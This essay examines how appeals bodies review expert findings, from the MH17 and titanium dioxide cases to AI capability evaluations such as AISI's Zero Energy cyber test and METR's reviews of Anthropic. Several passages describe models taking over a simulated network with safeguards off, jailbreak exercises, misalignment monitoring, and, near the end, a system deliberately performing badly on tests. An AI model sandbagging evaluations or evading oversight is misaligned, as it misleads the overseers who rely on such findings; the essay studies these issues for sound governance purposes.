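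The MH17 decision was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute. Russia appealed on 18 September 2025. According to *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025), the appeal challenges both the Council's handling of the evidence and its interpretation of the convention. The Australian government condemned the appeal, as reported in *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal* (Nelson, 2025).

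Russia says it filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026. In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, its foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the Council of adopting a biased investigation without properly studying the evidence. She pointed out that the Council's members are government representatives, not independent judges, and claimed that markings on missile fragments showed a Ukrainian origin.

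A Russian official said in RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) that the Netherlands and Australia will reply next and that hearings will follow. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026), issued in September for five governments, mentions the appeal but no ruling. It also notes that the European Court of Human Rights separately found Russia responsible in 2025.

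If the ICJ applies its "correct" test to the facts, it will have to decide for itself who fired the missile. Foysal argues that the Court should re-examine both law and fact but defer somewhat to the Council's assessment of the evidence. Otherwise, he warns, the Council stage would become a "warm-up exercise". As support, he cites the Court's 2020 ruling that procedural flaws were not a reason to annul a correct decision.

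That precedent only weakly supports deference, because in 2020 the Court had already answered the legal question itself. Deference on the evidence would also be harder to justify here. According to Foysal, Russia objects that the Council deferred to reports by the Dutch Safety Board and an international team of criminal investigators, and the Netherlands took part in both investigations. If the Council relied on the reports and the Court then relied on the Council, no independent body in this case would have tested the evidence. However, Russia passed up a chance to test it by not taking part in the final phase at the Council.

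Russia also argues that the convention does not apply to armed conflict, relying on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. If the ICJ agreed, it could reverse the Council without examining the facts. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, quotes the Council's answer that military operations escape Article 3 *bis* if they comply with international humanitarian law. Pezzano thinks an aggressor should not be able to use Article 89 at all, but concedes that this rule would be difficult to apply to eastern Ukraine in 2014.

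### Titanium dioxide and manifest error

The EU's courts have more experience with expert committees than the ICJ does. When an EU authority assesses complex scientific facts, the judges look for a "manifest error" rather than substituting their own assessment. But they also check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether the authority considered all the relevant information, and whether that information can support its conclusion.

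Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint and many other products. In 2017 the Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency concluded that it was a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. Based on that conclusion, the European Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders, with effect from October 2021. Manufacturers and other companies challenged the classification in the EU's General Court.

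The committee had relied heavily on a 1995 study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing very fine titanium dioxide particles. Large amounts of dust can overwhelm the lungs' ability to clear themselves, and tumours in overloaded lungs are weaker evidence that the substance itself causes cancer. To judge whether this had happened in the study, the committee had to estimate how much space the particles took up in the rats' lungs.

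To calculate the volume, the committee used the density of individual titanium dioxide particles. But fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than the particles in it. If clumping halves the density, the same mass fills twice the volume. The committee could therefore have underestimated the overload and given the study too much weight.

In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. It held that the committee had made a manifest error by leaving out relevant factors, including the lower density of the clumps, and that the Commission had repeated the error by following the committee's opinion. It also held that the classification applied only to substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, whereas this hazard depended on particles of a certain size accumulating in the lungs. France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August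 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

The case resembles the WTO's 2010 ruling on Australia's restrictions on New Zealand apples, in which the adjudicators also examined the steps inside a technical estimate. The court needed much less expertise to notice that the committee had left out clumping than it would have needed to decide which density the committee should have used, or how much overload makes a study unreliable. A stricter requirement that errors be "manifest" reduces the expertise a court needs but leaves more errors uncorrected.

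The judgments did not establish that inhaled titanium dioxide is safe. The committee could assess it again with a better calculation and reach the same conclusion.

### What each design costs

| Design | Speed | Finality | Protection against error | Expertise the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review (IAEA) | No delay after the finding | High, though the Board can revise its own finding | Only the state's chance to respond beforehand | None |
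| Due process only (Kyoto) | Waits for the next meeting of the parties, or longer | High, because an override takes a three-quarters vote | Catches unfair procedure but not wrong figures | Little |
| Full rehearing (CAS) | A day or so at the Olympics, but sometimes years | High once CAS has ruled | Strongest, including errors in the method | Most, reduced by the presumption |
| General court (ICJ over ICAO) | Years | High once the Court has ruled | Catches wrong results, though untested on disputed facts | Little for law, a great deal for facts |
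| Manifest error (EU courts) | Years | Lower, because the authority may decide again | Catches serious errors and omissions | Enough to follow the reasoning |

A slow appeal does less harm if the finding stays in force in the meantime, as it did under the Kyoto rules. The titanium dioxide classification also stayed in force for almost three years after the General Court annulled it, because such a judgment takes effect only once any appeal has failed. During that time, the paint companies remained subject to a classification that a court had already found unlawful. But under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends a Council decision of the kind made in the MH17 case, so Russia gains time from a long appeal.

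The presumption in anti-doping cases looks like the best way to reduce the expertise a reviewer needs while still protecting against error. Scientists examine the method in advance, when no particular athlete's career depends on the answer, and arbitrators can then focus on how the laboratory applied it. This works because laboratories use the same test on thousands of samples. Such a presumption would not have helped the ICAO Council, which had to reconstruct a single event.

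Limiting the grounds of appeal saves less time than it seems to, because states reframe their complaints to fit the permitted grounds. States at the WTO presented factual objections as legal ones, and Croatia presented a legal objection as a procedural one. The IAEA's standard agreement avoids this by excluding the finding from arbitration on any grounds, but this means that even a state with a good objection can't take the finding to arbitration.

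## 2025–2026: AI capability findings and how they are disputed

No treaty body yet makes findings about what AI systems can do. Companies test their own models, and outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American nonprofit METR also test some of them or review the companies' conclusions. An expert panel under an international agreement would have to do similar work, and states would probably dispute its findings on grounds similar to those raised against current evaluations.

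A capability finding sounds like a single fact, for example that a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. No treaty or technical standard lists what goes into such a finding, but the tests that evaluators publish suggest six parts:

1. a definition of the capability
2. tasks that stand in for it, since nobody can test a model on every network in the world
3. the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation
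4. a rule for scoring the attempts
5. a threshold that separates "can" from "cannot"
6. an inference from the test to the world outside it

Experts currently disagree about all six, including in the case of a prominent British test.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest simulated company network. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The network has stronger security than AISI's earlier test network, which was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy's designers planted no route in. AISI gave the models nothing but the objective of gaining administrative control of the research section.

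AISI tested three OpenAI models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
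| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials.

### Defining the capability

According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating in September 2026, about three months before AISI published its result.

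A state appealing against such a finding could first dispute the word "hardened". AISI's network had strong technical protections, but many security professionals would hesitate to call a network well defended if nobody responds to an attack. Judges would then have to decide what the agreement means by "hardened", with experts assessing how much protection a security team adds.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

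Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower figure indicating better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. An evaluator can measure perplexity without a simulated network or a judgement about what counts as success, but the parties would have to agree on the text and how to divide it into tokens.

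Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. This training can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

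Kaplan's objections are serious for an agreement that names particular capabilities. An expert panel would be unlikely to get a perplexity figure badly wrong, but nobody has shown how low a model's perplexity must be before it can break into a network.

### Tasks that stand in for the capability

Other tests of the same model had more mixed results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. A state that wanted to keep training could accurately cite the Elite result, and the expert panel could accurately cite Zero Energy.

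The difficulty labels are also less reliable than they look, because GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. The labels presumably reflect what people find hard, and a model may have different strengths. If an agreement set its trigger at "most Hard challenges", whether a model met it would depend heavily on who had sorted the challenges.

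Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. METR has a similar problem with its tests of skills useful for AI research. These skills are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A test named in an agreement could therefore be obsolete before the first appeal, but if the agreement let the expert panel replace tests, states could dispute each replacement.

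### How hard the testers tried

A model's score depends on how much time and money it gets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had set a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some earlier estimates of how long a cyber task models could complete. The median Zero Energy run used about 29 times that limit, though the tests differ. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures.

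Help Net Security reports that AISI thought a bigger budget, better software around the model, and a human to steer it could improve the results further. AISI therefore treats its results as a minimum.

More testing effort can also reverse a result. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, who paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 combined hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten.

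A model's success on a test is therefore stronger evidence that it has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. AISI's result shows that the two Astra models can take over a network of this kind under the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might mean that it lacks the ability, or only that nobody found the right way to use it. An expert panel would find it easier to defend a finding that a model has a capability than one that it does not. A state that wants to continue training also has little reason to help testers get its model to perform as well as it can.

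A state could also argue that a model is not dangerous if its safeguards usually make it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that in its tests Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a training trigger, it seems better to test without safeguards, because whoever holds the model can switch them off, as AISI's test required. But an agreement would have to specify this, or the question would come up in every appeal.

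The expert panel must also test the right version of a model, because a state could hand over an older version under the same name without lying. AISI found that a newer saved version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes running the evaluation on secure hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then check that the model under test matches the one in training. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips might not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state, and that secure hardware would not help if the evaluation itself was poor.

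### Marking the attempts

GPT-6 Astra started twelve runs, but an unrelated infrastructure fault ended one early. AISI reported that the model succeeded in all 11 completed runs. If the runs were independent, that result supports a true success rate above about 76% at 95% confidence. Counting the interrupted run as a failure lowers that bound to about 66%.

AISI was right to leave out a run that failed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if an agreement set its threshold at 70%, leaving out that run would decide the case. The 95% figure is also a choice. It amounts to a standard of proof, which the agreement would need to set separately from the threshold.

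Faults in the tests themselves can do more damage. SWE-bench Verified was a leading test of programming ability, in which models fix problems in real software. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), reports that OpenAI said in February that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which made them look more capable than they were. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which made models look less capable. It is therefore impossible to tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

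Human answer keys also contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model found. Two such errors, left uncorrected, would have lowered its score from 98% to 94%.

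This problem will probably get worse as models become more capable than the people who write the answer keys. An expert panel that marked strictly by its answer key could follow its procedure perfectly and still underestimate the model.

### Where to put the threshold

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy test, while both Astra models solved it every time. A trigger based on that test alone would have given states no warning that the threshold was near. Some companies therefore set early warning thresholds, which they expect a model to cross before it becomes dangerous.

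Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and outsiders disagree about whether it has been reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, since a warning is supposed to come before the danger. Under an international agreement, though, a halt might depend on whether the trigger is the warning threshold or the risk of catastrophe.

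METR also studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If an agreement set its trigger at a doubling, the best estimate would fall on the threshold, and the interval would range from well below it to well above it.

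Zvi also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had probably already passed a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's work.

Readers cannot settle this dispute themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the first WTO hormones case, the United States and Canada withheld data on the hormone MGA for a similar reason, and Europe lost on that point partly because the data were missing. An appeals body for AI would need some way to see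 confidential evidence, or the state being reviewed could control the record.

### From the test to real networks

Even a perfect test shows only what happened under its own conditions. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that Zero Energy did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that the network, unlike those of real companies, was small, had no real users or old equipment, and used none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.

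The setup error also limits what the test shows, because it let the models reach internal systems without first getting through the machines that face the outside world. The test therefore supports a finding that the models can take over this kind of network once they have a foothold, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could gain one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

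However, Haigh noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some British company networks.

Haigh's two statements are consistent, but they would support opposite results depending on how the trigger is worded. The Astra models probably meet a trigger worded "can compromise some company networks", but it remains unproven that they meet one worded "can reliably compromise a well-defended network".

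### Reviewing a risk assessment without redoing it

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the nearest current equivalent to a WTO panel examining a state's risk assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. METR published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new tests.

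Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or good training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

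In May, METR (2026) had similarly accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research while criticizing some of the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

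A reviewer doesn't need to know anything about AI to see that a blank answer is not a "no". Judging whether the survey's framing biased the answers takes some expertise, and METR drew on its own earlier research into such surveys. METR also gave its own opinion on the size of the risk, which a WTO panel may not do under the 2008 hormones test. That opinion was useful to readers, but an appeals body with less expertise might find it much harder to give a good one.

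METR had less independence than a court. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power, and according to Jurkovic and colleagues, its comments changed none of their conclusions. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access. A treaty body would need a legal right to the evidence, because a state that expected an unfavourable finding could otherwise refuse to cooperate.

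### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to putting an expert panel into law. It creates a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with "systemic risk". The alert must give facts and reasons, but the Commission decides how to respond. It may require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act does not list a halt to training among these measures.

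A model belongs in the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Neither criterion mentions a specific ability, such as breaking into a network.

A company can argue that its model is an exception despite the computing power used to train it. Six months after a classification, it can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, which looked for manifest error in the titanium dioxide case. The Act gives companies no separate appeal against the scientific panel's alert.

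After an alert, the Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate the model. A scientist who supported the alert could then test whether it was justified. In 2008, the WTO Appellate Body found unfair a similar arrangement in which two experts assessed criticism of reports they had helped write.

### Draft agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the proposed international agreements on thresholds, and it avoids capability findings where possible. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the 10^24 limit. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions under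 an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

A limit on computing power can apply before a training run starts, whereas testers can find a capability only once the model has it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data will make models trained with the same computing power more capable over time, so the limit may have to change. Somebody would then have to judge which capabilities had become possible below it. The proposal's one-page overview doesn't mention an appeal procedure, though a document that short might leave one out.

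Finke focuses more on when limits on AI should end. One option is a council of AI safety experts whose approval would allow states to relax the limits. Finke expects that states might disagree with the council because they weigh risks such as unemployment and human extinction differently, or because they are more or less cautious overall. Most of that disagreement would be about how much risk to accept, which WTO law lets each state decide. The council could avoid some of this disagreement by answering narrower technical questions.

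Finke also considers restrictions that depend directly on capabilities, such as autonomous self-replication or a certain level of cyberattack, but sets no thresholds for them, partly because nobody has yet defined capability levels that people couldn't easily get around. Finke instead recommends a five-year limit on computing, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit.

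The member states would have to agree to those conditions, and the organisation would then decide whether they had been met. Finke describes no way to appeal against that decision or to correct a mistaken finding. A state could withdraw from the agreement with four months' notice, but only because of extraordinary events.

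## How an appeals body could review an AI capability finding

No agreement in force makes a halt to AI training depend on an expert panel's finding, so the rules for an appeal have to be worked out by analogy. Some recent writing helps with parts of the problem.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses when the EU may require a company to test its model. EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. Regulators have some discretion in judging this if the assessment is complex and depends on evidence, and if a court could not do it any better afterwards. Mougan and colleagues also suggest that a useful evaluation is realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement. Appeals judges could use these qualities as a checklist, although the paper is about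 whether a regulator may demand a test, not whether the result is right.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that judges reviewing government decisions made with the help of AI should focus on procedure and leave the technical substance to expert audits. Judges would review an agency's decisions more sceptically if it skipped the audits.

Neither work covers appeals against a capability finding. Except where a source is named, the arguments and proposals below rest on analogy and are untested.

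### What does not carry over from trade law

Only the argument from expertise supports deference to the expert panel's finding. The constitutional argument does not apply, because the states choose their level of protection together when they write the training trigger. The finding then binds all of them, including any that would have accepted more risk.

That argument doesn't cover everything the expert panel might decide. Suppose the trigger is a success rate of at least 50% on some test, and the agreement does not specify how sure the panel must be. The panel has to choose between risking a needless halt and risking a missed capability. Experts in testing AI have no special authority over that choice, so judges would have little reason to defer to them on it. Mougan and colleagues find a similar value judgement in the more technical task of deciding whether two evaluations are equally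 informative when the evidence is incomplete. The states can avoid part of the problem by writing the standard of proof into the agreement.

Minority scientific views should also be treated differently in an AI appeal. Since the first hormones ruling in 1998, WTO law has let a state base its own ban on a minority view from a qualified and respected source. If a minority view were also enough to escape a halt on AI training, a state would need only one well-credentialed sceptic on the expert panel to expose other states to the risk. A dissent should therefore not defeat a finding merely because a good scientist wrote it. It can still help a state show that the finding is badly reasoned, if the majority has no answer to it. A state could also still rely on dissenting experts to ban training at home that the agreement allows.

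Another difference is that AI evidence is often easy to reproduce. Testers can run a saved model on the same network again within days, whereas nobody could repeat Europe's 17 hormone studies for an appeal. But the testers need the cooperation of the state that holds the model, which may be the state appealing.

### Forty runs

Suppose an agreement requires a halt if an AI system's true success rate at taking over a specified test network is at least 50%. The true rate is what testers would see over an unlimited number of runs. An expert panel of nine scientists oversees 40 runs, and the system succeeds in 26 of them. A setup error gave it extra access in six of those runs, and it succeeded in all six. Seven members count these six runs and find that the trigger is met, while the other two would exclude them. The state that hosts the training appeals.

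| | All 40 runs | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 26 of 40 (65%) | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 49.5% to 78% | 42% to 74% |
| Probability that the true rate is at least 50% | 97% | 84% |

The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit the results. The probabilities in the last row assume that the runs were independent and that every rate was equally likely before the test.

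Both sides have a reasonable case on the six runs. If the extra access made no difference, there was only about a 6% chance that all six would be among the 26 successes. That is suspicious but doesn't prove that the access helped.

Whether the six runs matter depends on the standard of proof:

- If the trigger only has to be more likely met than not, the finding is correct on either count.
- If the probability has to be at least 95%, the finding is correct only with the six runs included.
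- If the whole Wilson interval has to be at or above 50%, the finding is wrong on both counts. The majority's count misses by half a percentage point, and one more success would have been enough.

If an agreement did not settle this, parties would have reason to appeal nearly every close result. If the agreement required a 95% probability, the six runs would decide the case.

### The same finding under four standards

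| Standard | What the appeals body asks | What the expert panel must have written down | When the finding stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo review | Is there a 95% probability that the true rate is at least 50%? | Nothing in particular, though the judges need the test records | If the judges would count the six runs themselves |
| The 2008 hormones test | Do respectable evidence and coherent reasoning support the finding? | Why the test fits the trigger, and why the extra access did not matter | If the reasons hold up, even if the judges might have excluded the runs |
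| Objective reasonableness | Were the test's design and conduct reasonable for its purpose? | Why it chose 40 runs, what rules it set beforehand, and why it departed from any of them | If the plan was sound and the panel followed it or explained the changes |
| Due process only | Did the state get a fair hearing? | The notice it gave, the state's comments, the members' interests and the vote | If the procedure was fair, whatever the six runs show |

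Under de novo review, the judges would have to study the logs and decide whether the extra access helped. They would probably appoint experts to advise them. If those experts disagreed with the seven members, the judges would in effect be choosing between two groups of scientists.

Under the 2008 test, the result depends on how the majority explained its reasoning. Writing only that members "considered the access immaterial" would not be enough, because the ruling on Australia's apple restrictions requires assessors to document their judgements. A better explanation might be that in five of the six runs, according to the logs, the system took control by a route that did not use the extra access. Excluding only the sixth run leaves 25 successes in 39, which still gives a 96% probability. The judges could follow that reasoning without deciding for themselves how the system broke in.

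The EU's highest court drew a similar line in the titanium dioxide case. According to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release (2025), the lower court could find that the expert committee had left out relevant factors. But it should not have decided for itself whether the committee's figure for particle density was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. Under this approach, appeals judges could find that the expert panel had ignored the extra access, but could not decide how much the access had helped. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux thinks the Court's distinctions show that it is reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. The distinction is still useful here, because an expert panel can quickly reconsider a factor it left out.

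Judges applying objective reasonableness, the standard from the ICJ's whaling case, would look at how the capability test was designed. Under the 95% rule, at least 26 of 40 runs must succeed to meet the trigger. If the expert panel had planned 60 runs and stopped when the count reached 26 of 40, the judges would want to know why. Testers who check the score as they go and stop when they like it will find the trigger met too often. The judges would probably not choose between the majority and the dissenters on the six runs, just as the ICJ did not rule on the value of whales' ear plugs.

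Due process review is the easiest kind for the expert panel's finding to pass. If the state saw the logs, had time to respond and faced no biased panel members, the appeals body would uphold the finding even if the majority had misread the logs.

### Should judges look closely?

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a mistaken finding that halted an American company for that long could erase its lead. A deferential appeals body would leave many such mistakes uncorrected.

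Companies or governments might also capture the panel of nine scientists. Finke, writing about conditions for relaxing limits on AI, expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting such a condition whatever its purpose. They could try to influence the panel, and so could others who want to keep the limits in place after development has become safe.

The argument from expertise also assumes that the field has settled expertise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, which it attributes to rapid technological change. The skier Andrus Veerpalu's doping appeal is a good precedent for close review, because a full rehearing exposed a weakness in the drug test's cut-off.

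These are good reasons to examine a finding closely, but much weaker reasons for judges to replace it with their own. If scientists disagree about how to test an AI system, judges who listen to them for a week are unlikely to settle the matter. Judges can probably detect capture more easily from the members' interests, the test logs and the written reasons than from their own estimate of a success rate. If a halt proves wrongful, a company that kept a saved copy of the model can resume training from it without losing work. The company would still lose time, and the best remedy for that is a quick appeal.

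### The case for deference

The strongest argument for deference is the harm that a missed capability could do. Even on the dissenters' count, the probability that the trigger is met is 84%. If the only aim is to minimise expected harm, a halt is the better choice unless a needless halt would do more than about five times as much harm as a missed capability (the ratio of 84 to 16). Someone who fears a catastrophe would expect the missed capability to do more harm than the needless halt. By that reasoning, judges who annul the finding over six runs are increasing the danger to get a better explanation.

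But this is an argument about the standard of proof. If a missed capability is much worse than a needless halt, the states should require less certainty before a halt, perhaps a 70% probability that the system has the capability. Deference is a poor substitute because it also protects the expert panel's mistaken findings that a system lacks the capability.

Speed is only a partly convincing reason for deferential review. Such review should take less time than a rehearing, but a short deadline and a limited record would save time under any standard of review. Expertise is a better reason, provided the expert panel used its expertise. An expert who has studied hundreds of simulated attacks may recognise that the extra access was useless, and judges should give her opinion weight if she explains what she saw.

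### Would a check on procedure be enough?

Judges know more about fair hearings than about network logs, so an appeals body could review only the procedure behind a finding. Such a review could be quick, and it would prevent people with less expertise from overruling the scientists. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* says that the expectation of judicial review currently pushes agencies towards defensive documentation. An expert panel might react in the same way by hiding its doubts, which would make its published finding less useful.

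The weakness is that a fair procedure can produce a wrong number. States would also try to get around the limit, as Croatia did under the Kyoto Protocol. For example, a state could argue that counting the six runs denied it a fair test.

Procedural review is much more attractive if a second team has already repeated the test. The repeat test would be the counterpart of the audits that *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends. The judges would check that the second team was independent and used the same version of the model, and that the expert panel dealt with any difference in the results. Without a repeat test to check the substance, procedural review seems too weak for a finding that can stop a state's largest AI projects.

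A mixed standard fits the problem better. Judges would decide for themselves what the agreement means and whether the procedure was fair, but would apply the 2008 test to the science. UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent appellate tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025), which a UN trade law body prepared for negotiations on investment cases, divides the grounds of appeal in a similar way. A party could appeal any error of law, but an error of fact only if it was manifest or apparent on its face. Bias, a serious breach of procedure and a failure to give reasons are separate grounds. The last would be especially useful for capability findings, because judges could act on a missing explanation without first deciding that the science is wrong.

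### When the expert panel finds no capability

The state that hosts the training has no reason to appeal a finding that the trigger is not met. Other states must therefore be able to appeal, since they bear the risk if the finding is wrong.

The same standard of review can apply, but the expert panel should have to show more in its record. A failed attack may mean only that the testers did not bring out the system's full capability. The judges should therefore ask how much time, money and software the testers gave the system, and whether the state could have withheld its best version.

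Forty runs are also a weak basis for a negative finding. A system with a true success rate of 60%, well above the trigger, would reach 26 successes only about 32% of the time. At a true rate of 70%, it would still fall short about one time in five. If the expert panel treated every result below 26 as proof that the trigger was not met, it would often clear systems that had the capability.

It would be safer to allow three results. Applying the 95% rule in both directions gives these limits:

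| Successes in 40 runs | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 or more | The trigger is met |
| 15 to 25 | The test does not settle the matter |
| 14 or fewer | The trigger is not met on this test |

The middle result resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that it cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material. This result would keep the expert panel from presenting a lack of proof as proof of safety.

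Easy tests can support a negative finding better than hard ones. Mougan and colleagues give the example of HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the sections of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers get no such help, but a model that clearly fails is unlikely to succeed under realistic conditions. They suggest starting with tests like this, which take few resources, and moving to more realistic ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. An expert panel that followed this order could defend a negative finding without claiming that it had tried every possible attack. It would also have to explain how it checked whether the system was deliberately performing badly, since a failed test would then not show that the system lacked the capability.

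### Does the halt continue during an appeal?

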